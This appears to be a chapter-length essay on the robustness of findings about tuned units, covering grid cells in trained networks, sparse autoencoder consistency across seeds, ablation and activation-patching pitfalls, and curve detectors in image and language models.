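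A feature can be present before training and still matter afterwards. Zhong and Andreas showed in 2024 that transformers with random internal weights can learn to carry out some algorithms when only their embeddings are trained. The random layers perform much of the computation in those models, but a comparison with an untrained network would lead researchers to wrongly dismiss their contribution. Similarly, a rat's place cells might get their tuning from random connections and still help the rat navigate.

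## Repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one changes the network but keeps the analysis the same. Researchers can also vary their own choices, such as the cut-off, the shuffle, the random seed or what they train a network to output. A published result usually reflects one set of choices, and readers can't tell how many other sets would have led to the same conclusion. The dispute over grid cells in artificial networks is unusually informative because one group trained more than 11,000 networks to see which choices mattered.

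### The grid score and its cut-offs

To calculate a grid score, the researcher slides a copy of a cell's firing map over the original and records how well the two match at each offset. A triangular lattice matches itself whenever the offset equals the distance between neighbouring fields, so the resulting picture (the autocorrelogram) has a central peak with six others around it. The researcher cuts out a ring containing the six outer peaks, rotates it, and correlates it with the unrotated ring. If c₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, the score is

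G = min(c₆₀, c₁₂₀) − max(c₃₀, c₉₀, c₁₅₀).

A triangular lattice matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but not by the other three angles. Suppose a hypothetical cell has correlations of 0.55 and 0.48 at the first two angles, and −0.30, 0.05 and −0.22 at the others. Its score is the lower of the first two minus the highest of the other three, or 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43.

Whether a cell with a grid score of 0.43 counts as a grid cell depends on the laboratory's cut-off. *A local measure of symmetry and orientation for individual spikes* notes that researchers have used fixed cut-offs from 0 to 0.75. *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex* pooled 115,000 scores from shuffled recordings and used their 95th percentile, 0.468, as the cut-off for every cell. Other studies give each cell its own cut-off. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in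 freely moving mice* compares each cell's score with the scores from 1,000 time-shifted versions of its activity. It also tries rings of several sizes and keeps the highest score, so a fixed cut-off from a study that used one ring would be too low.

When cells are recorded in more than one session, researchers must also choose how many sessions a cell has to pass. The study with the pooled cut-off accepts a cell that passes in any one session, while *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* requires it to pass in two. If a cell without a grid has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each session, it will pass at least one of two sessions 9.75 per cent of the time and both only 0.25 per cent of the time.

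The choice of shuffle changes what is being tested, and Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess's 2017 paper, *To Be a Grid Cell*, is about this choice. Suppose a cell has five stable firing fields in no particular arrangement. Shifting its spikes in time smears the fields out, so the cell may score higher than its shuffled versions just because it has fields. *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* argues that the usual shuffles can therefore test for spatial tuning but not for a particular spatial pattern. *Grid Cell Firing Patterns Maintain their Hexagonal Firing Patterns* offers one solution: cut the fields out of the map and put them back in random places without overlap, so that only their arrangement changes.

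Clear grid cells pass under nearly any of these rules. In the *Framing* study, 308 of 1,332 units passed a stricter procedure, and their accepted maps had a mean score of 1.26. The choice of rule therefore changes the number of grid cells counted in rats but gives little reason to doubt that they exist. It matters more for artificial units, many of which have much less regular maps.

### Grids from learning to navigate

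Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help animals do this. If a network learned path integration and developed grid cells without anyone designing them in, that would suggest why the brain has them.

Two teams reported something like this in 2018. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained networks to turn a sequence of velocities into x and y coordinates. Some units developed grids, but the grids were square in square boxes and hexagonal only in triangular ones. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a more complex network to output the activity of simulated place cells and reported hexagonal grids in a square box.

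*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared the DeepMind units with low-pass filtered noise, which are maps made by adding random slow waves. The waves had at most 0.0625 cycles per pixel, or two and a half cycles across a map 40 pixels wide. Each map was therefore a few smooth blobs, which sometimes form a rough lattice by chance. The DeepMind units' grid scores were no higher than those of the noise, so the scores gave no reason to call them grid cells, though the units may still have carried information about position.

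Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* that even networks trained on tasks unrelated to space show grid-like behaviour. They take this as support for grid coding as an effective representation. Here too, a criterion that is easy to meet could explain the result, unless the units score clearly higher on it than filtered noise does.

Sorscher's team obtained much more regular hexagonal grids from a simpler network. They prevented the hidden units from having negative activity and gave each simulated place cell an inhibitory surround, so that it was excited near its centre and suppressed a little further away. Their 2019 paper, *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already explained why this works.

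To reproduce the place cells' activity through one layer of weights, the hidden units do best if they capture its leading principal components. When place cells cover the floor evenly, the similarity between two locations depends only on the displacement between them, so these components are waves, just as they are for smooth recordings. The shape of the place cells determines which waves come first. For Gaussian place cells of width σ, a wave of frequency k has variance proportional to e^(−σ²k²), which is greatest at k = 0, so the longest waves win. In a square box, those run parallel to the walls and combine into square grids. With an inhibitory surround twice as wide as the centre and equal to it in total strength, the variance is proportional to

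(e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²))².

This is zero at k = 0 and peaks at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. Waves of that length do equally well in every direction, so many patterns are possible. Requiring activity to be non-negative favours sets of three waves whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Because these vectors have equal length, they must point 120 degrees apart, and adding the waves together gives a triangular lattice.

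### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how much these choices matter. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser, random seed and, most importantly, the readout, the form in which the network has to report its position. A network passed the navigation test if its error was under 10 cm. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold, such as 0.8. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, and about 10 per cent of those had grid-like units.

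The 10 per cent figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on which networks the team chose to train. The team concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which raised the figure, and adding another thousand networks with x and y outputs would have lowered it. The comparison between readouts doesn't have this problem. Networks that output x and y coordinates, distance and angle, or the activity of Gaussian place cells learned to navigate but did not develop grids. Grids appeared with one kind of centre-surround readout, the "difference of softmaxes", and only rarely with similar readouts.

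One of those variants was the readout that the earlier papers described, a difference of two Gaussians with equal peak heights. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used the softmax version, which makes the centre and surround equal in total strength. In the formula above, a surround twice as wide as the centre and just as tall has four times its total strength, so the two no longer cancel at k = 0 and the strongest component is flat. Networks trained with the readout as published did not form grids.

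Even suitable settings often failed. The team searched 1,086 runs using differences of Gaussians that the theory allows, and one run beat the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings but different seeds did poorly.

The readouts that produced grids also look unlike real place cells, which often have several fields of varying size. When the team gave the simulated place cells several fields and a range of sizes, the networks navigated just as accurately but the grids disappeared. The networks that did form grids nearly always had a single spacing, whereas real grid cells come in several groups, or modules, with different spacings. The spacing in the networks grew with the width of the readout, as 6.5σ implies. Choosing σ therefore largely sets the spacing, so the model can't be said to predict it.

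Kenneth Harris, whose work on nonsense correlations came up earlier, told the McGovern Institute that trained networks are useful for making predictions, but that it is less surprising when one reproduces a known result, because networks have so many adjustable parameters.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher's team replied in 2022 that their theory already explained when grids should and shouldn't appear. They also argued that the grids were less fragile than claimed, showing that grids still appeared when the readout width varied between 11 and 13 cm.

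Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). They repeated their sweep of widths from 8 to 20 cm with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found grids at some widths but not others. Sorscher's team had released new code in which Gaussian readouts produced square lattices. Schaeffer's team traced these lattices to a high rate of dropout (randomly switching units off during training) combined with particular learning rates and optimisers. Changing any of these removed the lattices without impairing navigation. Schaeffer's team also found square and hexagonal lattices side by side in networks that should have favoured hexagonal ones.

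The theory correctly identified settings that would not give grids, but most runs inside the range it allowed did not give them either. Those failures count against the theory. The narrowness of the range does not, because the theory predicted it.

On the larger question, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues calls centre-surround outputs essential, but one of its headline points mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing. The critics object mainly, and rightly, to that shorter version. A feedforward network that receives no velocity signal, and so can't integrate a path, also develops hexagonal grids when it learns from the same place cells. Path integration is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for hexagonal grids.

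Comparisons with real neurons haven't resolved the matter. Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that weighted sums of units from such networks predicted firing maps in mice nearly as well as another mouse's neurons did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks with more varied activity score higher because they give the regression more varied signals to combine. In a control in the 2023 paper by Sorscher's team, random maps with the same mean and covariance as the mouse recordings also predicted the real maps about as well as another animal could. A network can therefore score very well on this test without having the right mechanism.

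In their review of the field, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) call the need for fine-tuning "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the right parameters. They consider the inhibitory surrounds a much more serious problem, because plain Gaussians fit hippocampal place cells better.

The review also gives path integration the more specific role of aligning the lattices, which all line up in a real module. Models that encode only position can produce hexagonal maps, but the maps tend to fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the maps, and this holds across several ways of building the network. Schaeffer's group later obtained several aligned modules by training networks with different objectives that rewarded distinct and evenly spaced codes for position.

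In their review, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate and biologically plausible code for position that supports path integration. They regard the variety of successful models as evidence of robustness. That is partly fair, but the models are not a random sample, because a team that sets out to explain grid cells is unlikely to publish a network without any. Dorrell and Whittington also count their own earlier theory among the most successful. According to the assessment eLife published with the review, the evidence for the path-integration account is "not yet as definitive" as the framing sometimes suggests.

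### Seventy teams with the same brain scans

The grid-cell dispute involved rival groups with positions to defend. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues studied how analyses vary without such a rivalry in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). They gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team to test the same nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way.

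For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant result. About 6 per cent did for each of three others, and 21 to 37 per cent did for each of the remaining five. On average across the nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

The teams' brain maps were much more alike before the teams applied a cut-off. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when they turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers, as also happens when laboratories label place cells. When the organisers pooled the maps statistically, they found consensus activation even for some hypotheses that most teams had rejected, so the majority answer isn't necessarily right. The size of an effect under each analysis is more useful than the number of analyses in which it was significant.

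### Do two sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) make similar choices, and the most arbitrary is the random seed that sets its starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. The popular TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, was less consistent across seeds than an older type that penalises total activity.

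Thirty per cent is far above chance. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, the closest of 131,000 random directions to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. The overlap clearly reflects the model that both SAEs were trained on. But a researcher who picks a latent at random and reports it as a feature of the model should expect a second SAE to lack a close match more often than not.

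Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should make consistency a priority, and reported a seemingly more encouraging score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. But this score is the average similarity of paired latents, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage of features that are shared. If 60 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, the average would be 0.80, yet only 60 per cent of the features would count as shared under a strict criterion.

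Changing the number of latents changes what counts as one feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that some latents in larger SAEs capture information that smaller SAEs miss, while others are more specific versions of latents in the smaller ones. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and neither the whole latent nor its parts are obviously the correct unit.

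The text used to train an SAE also matters. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs trained on chat transcripts could use a few latents to express a chat model's "refusal direction", which is active when the model declines a request. SAEs trained on general text did this much worse, presumably because such text contains few requests to refuse.

### Which failures count against a claim

A missing latent can thus mean several things, so the researcher has to decide in advance which of them would undermine the claim. The table gives a reasonable way to treat different failures, using the example of a reported latent for tax evasion.

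| What changes | What to look for | How to treat a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's random seed | A latent with a similar direction that activates on the same passages | Counts against calling this latent a basic unit of the model |
| The number of latents | The same latent, a broader one, or several narrower ones that together cover it | Counts against the claim only if none of these appears |
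| The training text | The same latent in an SAE trained on other text that mentions tax evasion | Counts for little if the new text hardly mentions it |
| The cut-off for "active" | Similar precision and recall | Counts against the label, though perhaps only for weak activations |
| The language model | A comparable latent in another model | Counts only against a claim about language models in general |

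A latent that fails the first test can still be useful in a monitor if it accurately detects tax evasion in new documents, whether or not another SAE would have found it. A probe may also recover the same information in every run. In that case, the information is stable and only the SAE's way of dividing it up has changed.

Testing only a few seeds gives little evidence of how reliably a latent reappears. If three new SAEs are trained, a latent with a true reappearance rate of only 37 per cent would still reappear in all three 5 per cent of the time. With ten new SAEs, the true rate would have to be 74 per cent for the latent to reappear in all of them that often. The researcher should also set the rule for a match beforehand.

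The report should then give the result for each setting separately, including the runs that failed. An overall figure such as "the feature appeared in 70 per cent of SAEs" has the same weakness as the 10 per cent for grid cells, because it depends on how many SAEs of each kind the researcher trained. If the latent appears in every SAE trained on chat transcripts and in none trained on web text, the claim should name chat transcripts as a condition, in the abstract as well as the methods.

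## Testing whether tuned units affect behaviour

A latent that reappears in every SAE with the same direction and tuning may still have no effect on what the model writes. Testing this requires silencing the unit, activating it or replacing its activity, and seeing what changes. Such interventions give the best evidence that a system uses a unit, but they can also lead to convincing, false conclusions, even about a machine that engineers understand completely.

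### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors. The "behaviours" they studied were the start-up sequences of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

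To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clean peak. Yet none of the five they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If a stage with a dark screen involves a lot of arithmetic, the transistors that do addition will appear tuned to dark pixels. Much the same problem arises when a neuron's activity drifts while the stimulus changes in blocks.

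For the lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The lesion stopped none of the games for 1,565 transistors, all three for 1,560, two for 200 and only one for 186. Calling some of that last group "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because they carry out simple operations that any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games whose start-up code uses a certain instruction. A transistor needed for that instruction will then seem essential only to Donkey Kong, but a fourth game that uses the instruction would need it too. A transistor that is stuck on is also not the same as a missing one, so forcing transistors off could have given different results.

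Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, using a method similar to PCA that doesn't allow negative values. One component followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, so this analysis was less misleading than the others. But the components gave almost no information about how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out, which is what an engineer wants to know. Jonas and Kording had also picked six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and comparing six components with 25 known signals gave 150 chances of a match.

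Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports mixed responses to the comparison between a chip and a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading". Evolution shaped brains for particular tasks, and they vary from moment to moment, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, whereas a chip runs any program without changing its hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, and said it isn't clear that current methods would ever reveal how the brain computes.

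Sejnowski's point about software is a good reply to the argument from transistor tuning curves. A transistor's role depends on the program running, so its relation to the screen can change from one game to the next, whereas a neuron in the visual cortex probably has a more lasting role. Redundancy is a weaker defence because, although it makes a single lesion less likely to stop everything, it also means that a harmless lesion doesn't show that the part was idle.

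Jonas and Kording also had little control over what the chip did. They could only watch the games start, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could choose what to show a cat. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that controlling which code the chip ran would have made the lesions far more meaningful. Their results are therefore a strong warning about recordings made during complicated behaviour, but a weaker one about experiments designed to isolate a single operation.

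*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes trained networks as a fairer test of analysis methods. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do. Training sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what algorithm an analysis should find. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it. A method then passes if it leads to a hypothesis that a further experiment confirms.

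### Stimulating fifteen place cells

A reviewer of Luo and colleagues' work on untrained networks complained that it ignored experiments in which stimulating place cells changed behaviour. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the most direct of these experiments. Mice with their heads fixed in place ran on a wheel to move along a 2-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, a mouse had to stop in a reward zone near the end, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

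The team had given hippocampal neurons two proteins, one that glows when a neuron is active and another that lets laser light activate it. In each session, they recorded about 600 neurons for 15 minutes and identified the place cells, usually just over a quarter of the total. They then chose one group to stimulate: cells with fields in the reward zone, cells with fields near the start, or cells that weren't place cells. Whenever the mouse passed the 105 cm mark, between the two zones, the laser stimulated the chosen group for about a second.

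When the team stimulated reward-zone cells, the mice licked more at the stimulation point, more than half a metre before the reward zone. Only about 15 of these cells responded to the laser in an average session. Stimulating start-zone cells didn't increase licking. Neither did stimulating cells without place fields, even though more neurons responded in those control sessions, so a general burst of excitation can't explain the effect. Seven mice had both kinds of place-cell stimulation, and comparing the two gave p = 0.016, the smallest value the test can give with seven animals (2/2⁷). Licking must therefore have increased more with reward-zone cells in all seven.

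The licking result alone doesn't show that the cells signal a place. Reward-zone cells are active when a mouse is slowing down and licking, so they might signal an expectation of reward or an urge to lick. Robinson and colleagues estimate that only one or two of the cells stimulated in a session follow reward wherever it is. The start-zone cells provide better evidence. When the team stimulated them in the middle of the track, mice ran past the reward zone more often than when it stimulated reward-zone cells, as if they thought they had further to go. An urge to lick wouldn't produce that error. This result is less well supported, though, because the team examined several measures of running, and average speed at the stimulation point didn't change.

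This is good evidence that the brain uses the signal, but it doesn't show that these 15 cells produced the behaviour by themselves. The stimulation also suppressed other place cells, and many cells, including some the laser hadn't targeted, had different place fields afterwards.

### Class-selective units in image networks

Experiments on artificial networks at first seemed to suggest the opposite. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced units in three image classifiers and compared the resulting drop in performance with each unit's class selectivity, the measure on which the invented Canada unit scored so highly.

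Highly selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.43, so silencing selective units tended to do less harm. Pooling the layers may explain part of that negative correlation. Units in deeper layers were more selective, and silencing them did less harm, which would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, they found no relationship in the later ones. They warned that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

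Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy for particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by just 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

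The worst of 365 class results will always look bad partly by luck, just as the best of 16,384 latents will look good partly by luck. But each class had 200 test images, so a 50-point drop means about 100 more images were misclassified, and the classes that suffered most were the ones you would expect from the units' preferred images. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict the damage to overall accuracy, but they found that it does predict the damage to the unit's worst-affected class.

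Ablation can only test a network that has already learned to rely on its units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need selective units in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

classification error − α × average selectivity,

so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In one network, discouraging selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, and lost only about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried.

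A network could avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity over mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most class-selective mixtures and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The networks may therefore have kept class-selective directions close to the output.

These results show that a network can learn to work without selective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. Ablating units in a finished network could not reveal this.

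### Backups, compensation and unusual activations

Redundancy is the simplest reason for an ablation to miss a unit's effect. Suppose two units carry the same signal, and a later unit responds if either is active. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests units one by one will conclude that both are useless. Testing every pair in a layer of 4,096 units would take about 8.4 million experiments, but researchers can use tuning curves to choose which units to silence together. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, and found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

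Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021), using networks that had learned to track their position. Deleting grid and border units impaired the networks only slightly, about as much as deleting units with less tidy tuning. The researchers suggest that the tidy units may not be especially important. The data are also consistent with both kinds mattering and each being able to largely compensate for the loss of the other. Removing spatial units from Luo and colleagues' networks left the same ambiguity.

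Compensation can also happen during the intervention. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they ablated part of a language model, later components that were normally quiet could become active and partly compensate for the loss. Suppose a component adds 5 points to the score of the right answer and a backup adds 1. If the backup rises to 4.5 when the first component is ablated, the total falls from 6 to 4.5. The measured effect is 1.5 points, less than a third of the 5 that the component contributed.

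Brains have more ways to adjust. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, used a laser to stimulate mouse hippocampal cells that had been active during a memory. Cells they had not tagged also changed their firing, while pairs of cells kept their usual relationships, so the network had responded with its own patterns instead of copying the one the laser imposed. Such stimulation can make an animal behave as if it remembers, which is usually explained by saying that the laser recreates the original pattern of firing. An experimenter who sees only the behaviour could therefore correctly conclude that the stimulation caused it but misidentify the neural activity that linked the two.

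False positives are more likely when an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. If a unit's activation is between 8 and 12 on every input, setting it to zero removes its information but also gives later layers a value that never occurred in training, and either change could reduce performance. Setting the unit to its average of 10 removes the information without introducing an unfamiliar value. But if a unit is zero on 95 per cent of inputs and 10 on the rest, zero is its usual value, and it never takes its average value of 0.5. When Morcos and colleagues ablated growing numbers of units in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to their averages harmed performance significantly more than setting them to zero, possibly because replacing hundreds of units with their averages slightly shifts the activations on every input.

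Many researchers now copy a unit's value from another input, so that each unit takes a value it could really have. The combination of values can still be unnatural. Robinson and colleagues kept the stimulated responses below the cells' natural peaks, but a mouse in the middle of a track would rarely have its middle-of-the-track cells and its reward-zone cells active together. Their experiment was designed to create this conflict. In a language model, an unnatural combination can trigger computations that no ordinary text would.

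A researcher can partly guard against this by trying several strengths and reporting the smallest one that works. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify number circles tenfold to steer a model's answers. This shows that the circles can control the answers, but it is weaker evidence about what they do at their normal size. Researchers can also make an equally large change in random directions for comparison, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they removed the dimensions that track line length.

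### Patching a dormant direction

Copying part of an activation from one prompt to another can mislead even when the change is small and every step is exact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. To patch a single direction v, where v has length 1, a researcher takes activations a and b from two prompts and replaces b with

b + (v·a − v·b)v.

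This gives b the same amount of v as a, without changing anything else in b. If the model then answers the second prompt as if it were the first, it seems v must represent the difference between the two prompts.

Suppose a component's activation has two numbers. The first is 4 for prompts about Paris and −4 for prompts about Rome, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but if it rose to 4, the model would answer "Paris". The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of the Paris activation, (4, 0), into the Rome activation, (−4, 0).

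| Part copied from the Paris prompt | Rome activation after patching | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (4, 0) | Rome |
| The first number | (4, 0) | Rome |
| The second number | (−4, 0) | Rome |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 4) | Paris |

The value along the diagonal direction differs between the prompts because of the first number, and changing it affects the answer because of the second. The model never uses this direction, since the second number doesn't change on real prompts. The direction seems to be exactly what the researcher was looking for only because the patch turns on a pathway that is normally dormant.

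An automated search for the direction with the biggest effect could easily find this one. Testing it on new prompts wouldn't expose the problem, because the patch would work there too. The problem can arise in many language models. The hidden layer of an MLP, the part of a transformer block that contains its neurons, is often four times as wide as its output, so at least three-quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on anything later.

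Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model has to work out which of two people received something. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that encoded the same information, and further experiments on the mechanism supported it, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

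They also connect the problem to editing facts in models. A small change to one layer's weights can make a model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, and such edits had worked even in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored. A dormant pathway would explain this, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some sensible explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples partly reflected how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. This objection has some merit, because a real feature can easily have a component that doesn't affect later layers. A researcher should therefore test whether the patch still works without that component. In the example, removing it leaves only the second number, which is the same for both prompts, so the effect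 disappears. The researcher should also copy the whole activation. If that doesn't change the answer but copying a single direction inside it does, the direction needs much closer examination.

### Curve detectors

The best example of tuning and intervention supporting each other comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied a family of about ten units in one of its middle layers. Each unit seemed to respond to curved lines at a particular orientation.

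The researchers drew artificial curves, varying their orientation and how tightly they bent. Every unit had a clear preferred orientation. As a curve turned, one unit's response faded while the next one's grew, and together the units covered the full circle. The artificial curves had no fur, sky or wheels in the background, so the responses couldn't have depended on those. The researchers also sorted by hand hundreds of photographs that had activated the units weakly or strongly. The strong activations came mostly from curves, while the weak ones were more mixed.

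The researchers next examined how the units are wired. The curve detectors depend on more than 50,000 weights, but these follow a simple pattern. Early units detect short edges, and later units combine these into lines and slight curves. Each curve detector then has positive weights from the units that detect lines and slight curves running along its preferred curve. The weights don't depend on the choice of test images, so they could have contradicted the tuning curves, but they were consistent with them.

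Finally, the team set the weights of a small network by hand, following the same plan, instead of training it. Its units responded to curves much as the learned ones did. When the team replaced the originals with them, InceptionV1 recovered part of the accuracy it had lost when its curve detectors were removed. A description that left out something essential would probably have failed this test. The recovery was incomplete, so the plan doesn't capture everything the learned units do. Still, few claims about a unit in any network, biological or artificial, have passed so many independent tests.

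### What carries over to language models

Language model researchers can already repeat some of these steps, but others remain difficult.

| Evidence for curve detectors | How far it can be repeated in a language model |
|---|---|
| Tuning curve along a continuous variable | Readily for numbers, dates and positions in a text; most subjects have no natural axis |
| Artificial stimuli | Easy to generate, but changing one property of a sentence often changes others |
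| Examples from the whole range of activation | Routine, usually with another model as the judge |
| Reading the mechanism from the weights | Possible for short paths; hard across many layers, because attention changes which tokens exchange information |
| A hand-built replacement | Practical in toy models, and very rare in large ones |

The work by Gurnee and colleagues on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably the closest match so far. It combined tuning curves, a mechanism and interventions. The main thing missing is a hand-built version of the mechanism that works inside the model.

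Researchers more often train a replacement than write one. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse features to replace a model's MLP layers. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The replacement helps researchers find possible mechanisms, which they then test by changing features in the original model. But it is weaker evidence than the hand-built curve detectors, because training can produce the same output through a different mechanism, which can work without anyone understanding it.

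Another approach is to use models that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a program with the right kind of quotation mark, they isolated circuits small enough to follow by hand. The model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, but did badly when they removed the circuit. Running both tests makes it harder to miss a backup. But these models are much less efficient than ordinary ones, and a circuit found in one may not exist in the models people use.
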